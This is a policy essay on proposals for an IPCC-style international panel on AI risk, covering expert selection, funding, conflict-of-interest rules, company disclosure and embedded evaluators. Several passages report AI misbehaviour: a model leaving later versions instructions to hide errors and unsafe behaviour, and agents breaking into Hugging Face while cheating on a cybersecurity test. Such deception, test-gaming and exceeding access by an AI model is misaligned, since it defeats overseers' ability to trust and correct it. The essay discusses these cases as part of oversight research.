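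The other obstacle was politicisation. Ho and colleagues wanted "a clear buffer" between the experts and policymakers who act on their countries' political and economic interests. They also wanted broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies and a majority of scientists in the working groups. They saw that these aims could conflict, because a more representative Commission might find it harder to agree. If member states nominated the experts, as they do at the IPCC, the science of AI risk would be too immature to keep political interests in check. A government that disputes a finding about warming has to argue against decades of measurements, but in 2023 it could have disputed a finding about AI risk by quoting another respected expert.

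This buffer would protect the experts from governments, but Ho and colleagues proposed no similar protection from companies. They also wanted the Commission to choose experts who work "at the cutting edge of technological development". In 2023 many such experts worked for the companies whose systems the Commission would study, so it would have needed conflict-of-interest rules at least as much as the IPCC does.

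Ho and colleagues concluded that the Commission's goal was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that the Commission might fail to build consensus, especially if it aimed for broad political representation. They suggested that the speed of AI progress might call for "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels". IPAIS is closer to such panels than to the Commission, because scientists would be in charge and governments have no stated role in approving its reports.

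### The designs side by side

Maas and Villalobos concluded that most proposals for international AI institutions were vague about the features an institution would need. The panel designs are also vague, particularly about who would choose the experts and what companies would have to do.

| | IPCC | IPAIS | GAIO (Mulgan and colleagues) | Commission on Frontier AI | Nature proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
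| **Mandate** | Assess climate science, impacts and possible responses | Evaluate AI capabilities, trends and risks, with a focus on safety and security | Collect and analyse facts about AI's risks and benefits | Build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Synthesize evidence on the effects of information technology, including AI |
| **Members** | 195 governments | "Broad international membership"; whether states or individuals, not specified | Governments, scientific bodies, universities and others | Governments, with broad geographic representation | Intergovernmental, representing UN member states |
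| **Selection of experts** | Governments and observer organisations nominate; the Bureau selects | Not specified | Member organisations nominate; who selects, not specified | Not specified; states would nominate under the IPCC model | Not covered in the notice or the review |
| **Outputs** | Assessment reports, in cycles of five to seven years | Regular evaluations; interval not specified | Annual report, incident database, registry, pooled data, studies by working groups, policy options | Assessments, and possibly research agendas and a conceptual framework; interval not specified | Evidence syntheses; interval not covered in the notice or the review |
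| **Powers** | None over national policy | No regulatory powers | None over national policy; might set rules on access to models | None specified | None described beyond leverage to obtain data |
| **Place of companies** | Their staff may be authors, under a conflict-of-interest policy | Share information voluntarily; their staff may join; the panel protects their intellectual property | Membership not specified; whistleblowers may report on them | Not specified | Panel would persuade them to share data; membership not covered in the notice or the review |

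## How would the panel have learned what AI companies know?

Climate scientists publish most of what they know, so IPCC authors can work from journals, and a reader who doubts a finding can look up the study behind it. But an AI company can keep private how much computation went into a model, what the model did in early tests and how staff use unreleased versions. A panel that relied on the open literature would have learned only what the companies chose to publish about these things.

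In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and Schmidt proposed that companies voluntarily report to a trusted panel, with public information as the fallback. The duty of confidentiality that Suleyman and colleagues listed under "impartial" was meant to encourage companies to share detailed information.

### Why a company would share

Developers have some reasons to cooperate with such a panel. Their warnings carry more weight if an outside body repeats them, and a voluntary scheme that works makes a compulsory one seem less urgent.

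Companies have at least as much reason to withhold information from the panel as to share it. A company that reports a dangerous ability in its model looks worse than a rival that reports nothing. The panel could have corrected for this by publishing a list of who had answered which questions, but neither founding text suggests one. Legal risk is another deterrent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called one security breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Whatever the court decides, company lawyers who have read about the case will be reluctant to give a panel a frank list of incidents.

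Aviation offers a partial solution. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts, where participants wanted a trusted third party to help companies share information about AI risks. Their example was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was created because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. NASA does not regulate airlines, and IPAIS would have had the same advantage, since it was to have no regulatory authority. But NASA's voluntary scheme also depends on a legal promise by the US aviation regulator to waive some penalties for people who report. The workshop participants suggested similar "safe harbor" protection for those who disclose an AI risk before anyone has fixed it. Only governments could have promised that to companies reporting to IPAIS, and the signatories did not ask them to.

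### What the panel could have published

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to establish models' technical specifications. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the Carnegie summary, explained why it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. It said that some of this information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Compute and training information make up much of a technical specification, so a panel that kept its promise to protect intellectual property might have answered one of its main questions but not been free to publish the answer.

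The panel could still have published conclusions based on confidential information. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured tiered disclosure, in which everyone gets the general insights and only trusted technical bodies get the detailed scenarios and numbers. This suits a government with security clearance better than a panel modelled on the IPCC. The IPCC invites outside experts to check its drafts against the literature and publishes their comments, but nobody outside the panel could check a finding that rested on a confidential file.

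A broad international membership would make it harder for the panel to get access to company files. Companies want to know who is reading their files, and IPAIS would presumably have had members from countries that compete with the United States in AI. When OpenAI agreed in 2026 to let outside researchers work in its offices, it kept the right to approve individual members of at least one team. The likely compromise is that a small group would see the files and the other members would trust its account of them. Most governments would then be relying on the judgement of a few experts whom the companies had helped to choose.

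### What companies have disclosed voluntarily

Voluntary disclosure has worked better than a sceptic in 2023 might have expected. Leading developers now usually release major models with a system card, a document describing the tests they ran and the dangers they looked for. They also give some outsiders early access to models. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5, released in 2025, it arranged outside assessments of abilities that included deception and offensive hacking. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company said it reports outside testers' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI itself judges when that condition is met.

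Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving later versions instructions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Government testers have relied on the same goodwill from companies. The UK and US safety institutes had no regulatory powers, but by October 2024 they had obtained private access to leading models before release, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). Critics worried that this closeness would weaken oversight and reduce the appetite for regulation. The institutes also had to work out how to handle trade secrets, a problem IPAIS would have faced with more governments involved.

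The best evidence for Suleyman and Schmidt's idea comes from early 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Four competitors reported to one trusted body with no law requiring it, roughly as the op-ed predicted. However, the companies might have been less open with a multinational panel than with a single specialist organisation.

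METR has also shown how an outsider can use confidential evidence honestly. When it examined Anthropic's claims about the risks of automating AI research, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to indicate which conclusions depend on material that readers cannot see, so that they know when they have to trust METR.

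The panel's fallback, gathering public information, would have missed much of what happens inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. Others depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A panel that relied on public documents would have learned of the break-in only once it was made public.

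### What the law now requires

Some disclosure is now mandatory. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to document them for the EU's AI Office, and makers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted duties for frontier developers.

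These laws send information to the public or to one jurisdiction's authorities. An international panel would still need regulators to pass on the confidential part, and secrecy rules could stop them. The reports may also be hard to compare, because the EU and Californian rules largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined, according to Jackson and colleagues. A panel could help by reading all the filings together and pointing out where companies had measured different things under the same name.

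### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the companies promised more than any law required. Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same "employee-like access". Later that month executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) took the accord as a sign that no government regulation was coming for now.

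Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight when making decisions.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and already ran a joint business group with the firm.

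OpenAI first published its terms for outside safety assessors. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that they include four areas for assessors and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

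Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to relevant code, training results and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell its readers so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

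Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December, to check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deceptive or manipulative behaviour. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests the company granted or refused. It will see at least one model available only inside the company, but it may not publish results about such models. Only a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If IPAIS had accepted the same condition, it could have studied the newest systems but told governments only about older ones, which would have defeated the purpose of an early warning.

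METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics think all this falls short of what Altman promised. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and notes that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in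 had only six days on site. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the complaint about access does not rest on its word alone, since Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but concludes that it does not meet the September pledge. The published terms support both points. METR's pilot with four companies came before the break-in, so outsiders could get access to internal models without a scandal. But the promise of employee-like access came after the break-in, and IPAIS, if founded in 2023, would have had to negotiate without that pressure.

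### The speed problem in spring 2026

Even with excellent access, a panel could have reported new capabilities late. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The yearly International AI Safety Report had come out in February, too early to include this result.

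If IPAIS had existed and kept the same calendar, a minister reading its latest report that spring could have learned, at most, that no model had yet finished the exercise. That would have been true in February but out of date in April. If the panel had waited for its next edition to correct the record, the correction would have come in February 2027, about ten months later.

IPAIS could have avoided this delay by sending governments a note within weeks, because the institute had published its result. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that events such as the release of a much more capable model should prompt an update to a risk model, without waiting for a fixed date. The International AI Safety Report had already issued shorter updates between editions in 2025.

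Such a note would have been more useful than a copy of the headline. With only three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in ten to six in ten, if the attempts were independent. Success in a simulation also does not give the rate against a real, defended network. Governments with their own testers could work this out, but many have none, and they would have gained most from a panel that explained the result quickly.

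Reporting on unpublished company information would have taken longer. METR's pilot stopped gathering evidence on 16 March 2026, and its report came out in May, even though METR is small and had no governments to consult. IPAIS would have needed at least that long with similar access, and longer if governments had to approve the text.

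## Could the panel have been independent of both governments and companies?

Companies would have had some influence over IPAIS because they held much of the evidence it would have needed. Outsiders can also influence a panel by choosing its experts, funding its work or approving its text. Protecting a panel from one kind of influence does little to prevent the others. For example, an expert whom no government chose may still depend on a company for research money.

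Suleyman and his co-signatories tried to deal with these pressures by asking for scientists instead of diplomats, stable funding and no regulatory authority. The lack of regulatory authority helps, because lobbyists gain less from influencing a body that cannot ban anything. But the IPCC cannot ban anything either, and governments still argue over single words in its summaries because those words may reappear in treaty negotiations. Governments and companies would likewise have reason to influence an AI panel if anyone acted on its reports.

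### Appointing the experts

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* objects to "political appointees or diplomats" serving on the panel, but this objection doesn't restrict who chooses the members. A minister could appoint a computer scientist, and a scientist who owes the post to a minister or a company may hesitate to offend them.

At the IPCC, governments elect the Bureau, and the Bureau picks authors from the nominees. Critics found errors in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. In 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair responded by asking the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) concluded that the IPCC lacked criteria for selecting its key participants and recommended formal ones.

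They also found that money narrowed the choice of co-chairs. Each working group has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and a support unit with the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff. One co-chair's country pays for that unit, and up to 2010 only developed countries had been willing to do so. The co-chair from the paying country generally had a "particularly strong voice" in the group, although the two are formally equal. IPAIS would also have needed support staff. If companies had lent them, as governments do at the IPCC, the companies could have gained a similar advantage without appointing any experts.

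*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out appointment rules in much more detail than the IPAIS signatories had. Morse, Trager and Lall wrote in April 2025, while UN member states were negotiating a scientific panel on AI, and tried to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. Under their plan, the UN's technology office would vet applicants and propose a list for a council of 40 governments to approve. The 15 to 20 experts on the main committee could not work for a government or a company, or earn significant consulting fees from either.

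This would stop ministers from sending their own people, because the council could only approve or reject names that the UN had already filtered. Politics would still play a part, since UN officials also have to keep governments happy. The experts would serve renewable two-year terms, so anyone who wanted a second term would have a reason not to annoy the council. A single, longer term would avoid that problem, but weak members would stay longer.

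### Paying for the work

Suleyman and Schmidt expected IPAIS to be "cheap to run", and the IPCC's example partly supports them. In 2010 the IPCC's secretariat had ten people, its chair drew no IPCC salary, and its authors worked unpaid. But universities, government laboratories and non-profits often supported the authors while they wrote. If IPAIS had copied this arrangement and recruited from the private sector, as Suleyman and colleagues wanted, AI companies would have been paying some of the people who assessed them, so a low budget could have made the panel less independent.

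Government money has its own risks, as the United States' departure from the IPCC showed. Losing a contributor would do even more harm to a new panel that had only a few.

Philanthropists are another possible source of funding. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) proposed that foundations should pay for an international AI body and start it without waiting for governments to agree on one. They estimated that private foundations in the United States gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. The governance and policy share comes to roughly $17 million a year for the whole field, probably enough for a small secretariat if foundations were willing to redirect some of it. Deb worked for the Omidyar Network, a foundation, so he was making a case for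 his own sector. Foundations have some freedom because they do not answer to voters or customers, but they can change their priorities whenever they like, and one whose endowment came from technology shares would not be a neutral funder.

A panel run by scientists would not escape the problem either. Bommasani, who wants the NeurIPS conference to lead consensus on AI policy, acknowledges the conference's "extensive funding dependence" on the AI industry and the industry's presence in its leadership. He thinks the organisers can manage this much as they manage conflicts of interest when they review papers. The comparison works better for individuals, who can step aside as a reviewer would from a friend's paper, but it seems weak to me for funding, because the whole conference relies on the money.

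The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt founded, designed a mixed budget for a forum that would set standards rather than serve as a scientific panel. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* is undated, but it mentions an AI model from May 2023 and its notes cite several websites last consulted in 2023, so it dates from around the same time as the IPAIS proposal. The forum would work under the G20, and national regulators would apply its common standards. Its members would include governments, as well as companies whose AI systems exceeded a certain threshold of computing power.

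Governments would pay most of the forum's costs, each in proportion to its votes. Companies would pay a minority share, divided among them according to market value. SCSP feared that a perception that private money had bought influence would "undercut the entire initiative". In 2023 this formula would have charged large companies such as Google and Microsoft far more than Anthropic or Inflection. Neither Anthropic nor Inflection was publicly traded, so someone would have had to estimate their value.

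The voting rules would give companies more power than the budget suggests. States would together have two-thirds of the votes and companies one-third. Each state would get at least one vote, and states with more qualifying companies would get more. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 states belonged and ten companies qualified, seven of them American, two Chinese and one from another member state. The United States would have 7 of the states' 27 votes, or about 17% of all votes. The US government and the ten companies would then have just over half of all votes and could outvote everyone else. SCSP did not specify what majority a decision would need, but companies would clearly need few allies.

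IPAIS could have taken government money without giving governments votes. Interested parties can fund honest work if they cannot choose who does it or edit the result, and the 2010 review of the IPCC is a good example. The UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, paid for the review under a $950,000 contract, and several governments also contributed. Yet the InterAcademy Council's own board chose the committee from the nominees of science academies, and the committee criticised the IPCC's management at length in its report.

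### Approving the text

Line-by-line government approval drew more concerns and suggestions than any other part of the IPCC's process when the InterAcademy Council's committee sent out a questionnaire. Most respondents thought it important that governments accept the findings, but many suspected that delegates requested changes for political reasons. Approval sessions commonly end with an all-night meeting, so the people with the most endurance, or the countries with the largest delegations, can have the most influence. A scientist who works for a government may also have to contradict their own country's delegation.

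The committee did not want to end government approval. It pointed out that governments with opposing aims may offset each other's influence, and that the authors can reject changes that conflict with their report. It suggested approving the text by section instead of by line, and recommended that governments send written comments in advance.

Governments have fought hardest over findings that affected their position in negotiations. In 2014, according to *Governmental Approval*, they clashed over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Some frustrated authors suggested that policymakers had in effect written the summary. Governments can also weaken a text by adding caveats and vague terms. An AI panel would face the same trouble if it published, for example, a chart showing which countries'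 models were easiest to misuse.

But government review also improves reports. Mach, Freeman and colleagues found that it generally makes the summaries longer, so governments do not simply cut what they dislike, although the extra words can clarify a finding or blur it. *Governmental Approval* reports that most comments make the text clearer. The best example is the glacier error, which the authors left in the main report even after two expert reviewers questioned the passage in the second draft. When the Indian government reviewed the draft summary, it called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked for a reference or a deletion, and the authors reworded the summary. India may have read the claim so carefully because of its obvious interest in the Himalayas.

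In return for this influence, governments commit themselves to the findings. They are not supposed to dispute an approved summary in other negotiations, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. In comments collected by the IPCC (2010), one government called line-by-line approval "essential" to a summary that is useful and represents a consensus.

The commitment has limits. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated on the record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal that the UN climate talks "welcome" the report. Approval did not change the US government's mind, but it did force the government to state its objection openly, which a panel outside government could not have done.

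With no delegates to satisfy, IPAIS would have worked faster and been freer to name countries or companies, but a minister who disliked a finding could have ignored it. The panel's expertise might have been enough for governments that already wanted advice, but it would have done less to persuade those that distrusted its mostly American founders.

Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise in which experts would write an annual report and the council of 40 governments would approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. Any government could add a footnote saying it disagreed, but changing the experts' wording would take 27 votes, so a single country could not hold up a sentence the way it can at the IPCC. The report as a whole would need the same majority, though, so 14 governments together could still block it.

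The plan would also let four working groups publish reports every six months, and extra ones on urgent topics, without asking the council. The reports would be preliminary until the groups had consulted the main expert committee. Governments would get quick warnings from scientists and, once a year, a slower text that they had accepted. This suits AI better than a system in which governments approve everything or nothing, because a finding about a new model can go out of date during a long negotiation, while a general conclusion about risk is likely to last longer and needs more political support.

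### Company experts on the panel

The IPCC does not conduct primary research or propose policies, and IPAIS was meant to work the same way, but the IPCC still needed rules on conflicts of interest. An author who only reviews other people's work can favour an employer by giving its studies more weight or by describing its critics' findings as uncertain. According to an IPCC background paper, the 2010 review called for "a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy" covering everyone directly involved in preparing reports. The IPCC adopted a policy in 2011, more than twenty years after it was founded.

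The policy, which the IPCC (2024) has since amended, distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A person has a conflict if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. Bias means a strongly held view, and the IPCC deals with it by putting people with different views on the same team. By this standard, a researcher convinced that AI could cause human extinction is biased, and so is one convinced that it could not. Someone who owns shares in an AI company has a potential conflict, whatever they believe.

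IPCC authors and Bureau members must declare current jobs, consulting work, research money, investments, patents and relevant unpaid posts. Had they joined IPAIS under these rules, Schmidt would have had to declare his investments in Inflection and Anthropic, and Matheny his seat on Anthropic's trust. Declaring an interest does not automatically bar someone, who can, for example, sell the investment or withdraw from the decisions it affects. In exceptional cases the IPCC can keep an author with an unresolved conflict who makes a "unique contribution", but it must publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author.

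The IPCC (2013) described one Bureau member whose case needed a closer look, and the conflict-of-interest committee cleared the member after two teleconferences. According to its report for 2025, the committee reviewed forms from all 46 members of the IPCC's two Bureaus and found no conflict (IPCC, 2026). The rules may have discouraged people with conflicts from applying, or the committee may be lenient. Outsiders cannot tell, because the forms are confidential and the IPCC destroys them five years after the cycle ends. Most of the committee's members are IPCC leaders, although they are not allowed to judge their own cases.

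The exception for unique contributions would have caused more trouble at IPAIS than it does at the IPCC. Climate science has plenty of experts with no ties to oil companies, so the IPCC can treat the exception as rare. In 2023 few people outside the leading AI companies had trained a frontier model, so many company researchers could have claimed to be irreplaceable. The conflict-of-interest rule also covers only current interests, so a former employee who had sold their shares would normally be free to serve, even a month after leaving. Morse and colleagues also allow former employees to serve.

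The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for panels of science academies, rejects rigid standards because the most competent people in a field often hold several positions, and a position that looks like a conflict may bring knowledge the panel needs. This is a fair point, but the policy leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever selects the panel.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that company experts can be useful. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees include industry engineers, who help assess whether substitutes work and what they cost. Members serve as individuals and must disclose their interests, and governments decide when to phase a chemical out. Governments had the panel's assessments when they brought several of those dates forward in the 1990s, which would be surprising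 if industry had captured the panel. However, some large chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so a faster phase-out could make them money.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, is much stricter. It brings experts together to judge whether a substance can cause cancer, and it bars people with a relevant conflict of interest from taking part in that judgement. If it needs their knowledge, it can admit them as "invited specialists", who may contribute information but may not draft the interpretation of the cancer data. Excluding company experts can keep a company's interests out of the judgement, but it cannot make the company accept the result. In 2015, IARC's experts classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. The EU's food safety agency came to a different conclusion that year, and the manufacturer attacked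 IARC's work.

The two bodies ask different questions. An engineer who reports that a substitute works may be helping their employer, but a toxicologist doesn't help their employer by reporting that its product causes cancer. An AI panel would have to ask both kinds of question. Company researchers would be among the best people to explain how a model was trained or why a test gave misleading results, but they would be poorly placed to rate how dangerous the model is. IPAIS could have used company experts for the explanations and left the ratings to others, much as IARC does with its specialists.

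Morse and colleagues would keep company staff off their main committee but allow up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society in each working group of 15 to 20. A separate industry council would comment on drafts and could add a footnote to the annual report if its members agreed unanimously. These experts could still have a lot of influence in a working group if they knew more than the other members, but at least the others would know their affiliations.

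Suleyman and colleagues specified none of the rules that would reconcile freedom from commercial bias with recruiting from companies:

- what members would have to declare, and whether the public could see it
- who would decide that a member had a conflict, and when that member would have to step aside
- how many members could come from companies
- how much of the budget could come from companies, or from any single payer
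- whether governments or companies could ask for changes to a report before publication

The signatories could have copied a starting point for the first two from the IPCC, whose policy was nearly twelve years old by then.

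## Should the panel have covered only safety and security risks?

Suleyman and colleagues wanted IPAIS to work on safety and security and to leave "other research and policy issues to different fora". They did not define safety, and in 2023 the word could cover many kinds of harm. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination and bias among the harms that safe systems should avoid, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Five days after the IPAIS summary came out, US Vice President Kamala Harris said in a speech that policymakers should address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities (quoted in Chen 2023, *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*).

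The signatories evidently meant a narrower scope. Their summary is about frontier AI and the technical evidence on what it can do. A panel with that scope would probably have studied whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, but not whether an older system treats job applicants unfairly or helps police follow people through a city.

### The case for a narrow scope

In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman and Schmidt argued that a narrow scope would make the panel "cheap to run, impartial and independent". A narrow scope would save money, but it wouldn't guarantee impartiality or independence, because a panel can study a single subject and still favour the companies it relies on.

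Speed is a better argument for a narrow panel. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, thought that even a narrow assessment would struggle to keep up with AI. They added that each new topic gives governments something else to disagree about, and one disagreement can derail the whole process. Breadth may also change how a panel makes decisions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) cites the wide range of subjects as a reason to let two-thirds of governments approve a report.

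Governments and scientists spent almost ten years getting the IPCC started, and its first report came two years later, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site. When the article came out, some people in the industry were predicting human-level AI within about three years. A narrower assessment can be much faster. The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, and its team presented an interim version about six months after governments commissioned it. Some 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, compared with the hundreds of scientists who write an IPCC assessment. Some of the difference arises because governments do not approve the safety report line by line.

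Rival governments might also find a narrow scope easier to accept. They disagree deeply about surveillance, privacy and online speech, because these concern how each state treats its own citizens. But no government wants a terrorist group to get help with a biological weapon, so the United States and China might both accept a report on that danger. The October texts do not make this argument, but it fits the hope in Bremmer and Suleyman's August essay that the two countries would cooperate against AI systems that could threaten states.

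The argument is weaker for other security questions. Criminals could misuse a model that finds software flaws, but a government's own hackers could also find it useful, and neither country would be keen to let an international panel measure how good its models are. The OECD article lists security among the sensitive topics that complicate global discussions, alongside labour and economic effects. Pouget and colleagues name China and France among the countries that a narrow report might frustrate, because they worry more about missing out on the technology. China still nominated an expert to advise on the International AI Safety Report, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does not list the United States among the nominating countries, so a narrow scope has not been enough to keep both involved.

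### The harms it would leave out

Two days before the op-ed, Wendy Hall, a University of Southampton computer scientist who had co-chaired the UK government's 2017 review of AI, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee. Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel* discusses her remarks alongside the op-ed. She was talking about British policy, particularly the government's new AI taskforce, but her argument also applies to IPAIS.

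In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Hall complained that since March the government had been "looking down the tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought it right to study these risks, but cared more about regulating face recognition, which was already a mature technology, and about the threat deepfakes pose to democracy. Lord Lipsey, a committee member, replied that risk depends on severity as well as likelihood. A meteor is very unlikely to wipe out the earth, he said, but the result would be so terrible that many people think we should take precautions. Hall answered that AI would not kill everybody "in our lifetimes", but she gave no reason, and this is the weakest part of her case.

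Hall's view of institutions is more useful for judging IPAIS. When the committee's chair asked whether the taskforce should take on a broader agenda, she said that "would be the wrong thing to do". She wanted the government to bring back the AI Council, an advisory body it had disbanded that year, with a much broader remit. So she accepted a narrow body as long as a broad one existed beside it.

This makes the "different fora" crucial for IPAIS, but the signatories did not name any. The Global Partnership on AI had researched a range of issues, but it was not an assessment body like the IPCC. IPIE, the panel of scientists launched in May 2023, covered misinformation but not bias or unemployment. GAIO had a broader remit but was only a proposal. If governments had set up IPAIS that winter, they would have had a prominent body assessing the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, but none of equal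 standing for discrimination or police surveillance.

Some evidence suggests that a narrow focus draws attention away from other work. Jeremy Silver, who ran Digital Catapult, a British organisation that helps businesses adopt new technology, told the committee that officials had left other projects to prepare for the Bletchley summit. Hall blamed the same focus for Britain's fall from third to fourth in an index of how ready countries are for AI. That fall is weak evidence, since Singapore, which overtook Britain, may have improved. Silver's remark is stronger because he had worked with some of these officials. ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reports that the committee later concluded the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety.

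The dangers of frontier AI would also be hard to separate from older problems. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, told the committee that students could always pay someone to write their essays, but few did. ChatGPT made cheating free, and she had not foreseen that honest students would begin to worry about false accusations. A panel on frontier AI would have to decide whether to cover a familiar harm once a new model makes it much more common.

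Other critics objected to the methods that a narrow panel would use. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House's science office, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety "inadequate to address critical questions". They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies the risks of AI in the context of the people and institutions around it (Lazar, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*).

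If sociotechnical researchers are right that AI risks depend partly on social conditions, a panel limited to safety and security would suffer from drawing on fewer disciplines. Whether a chatbot's advice leads to a biological attack depends partly on who can buy the materials, how laboratories control access and what the police notice. A panel of computer scientists would know little about any of this. The IPAIS summary left room for other experts, so its signatories could have met this objection without widening the panel's scope. The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to, since *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* describes "significant overlap" in the outcomes they want.

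### Who would join, and who would set the agenda

A country that builds no frontier AI has less reason to join a panel that leaves out AI's benefits, and in 2023 most countries built none. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI tools, compared with under 10% in many poorer economies. A UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. IPAIS could have invited those countries and kept its narrow scope. An engineered pandemic would threaten them too, so they have a reason to read the panel's reports, but they have less reason to commit scarce money and experts to producing them.

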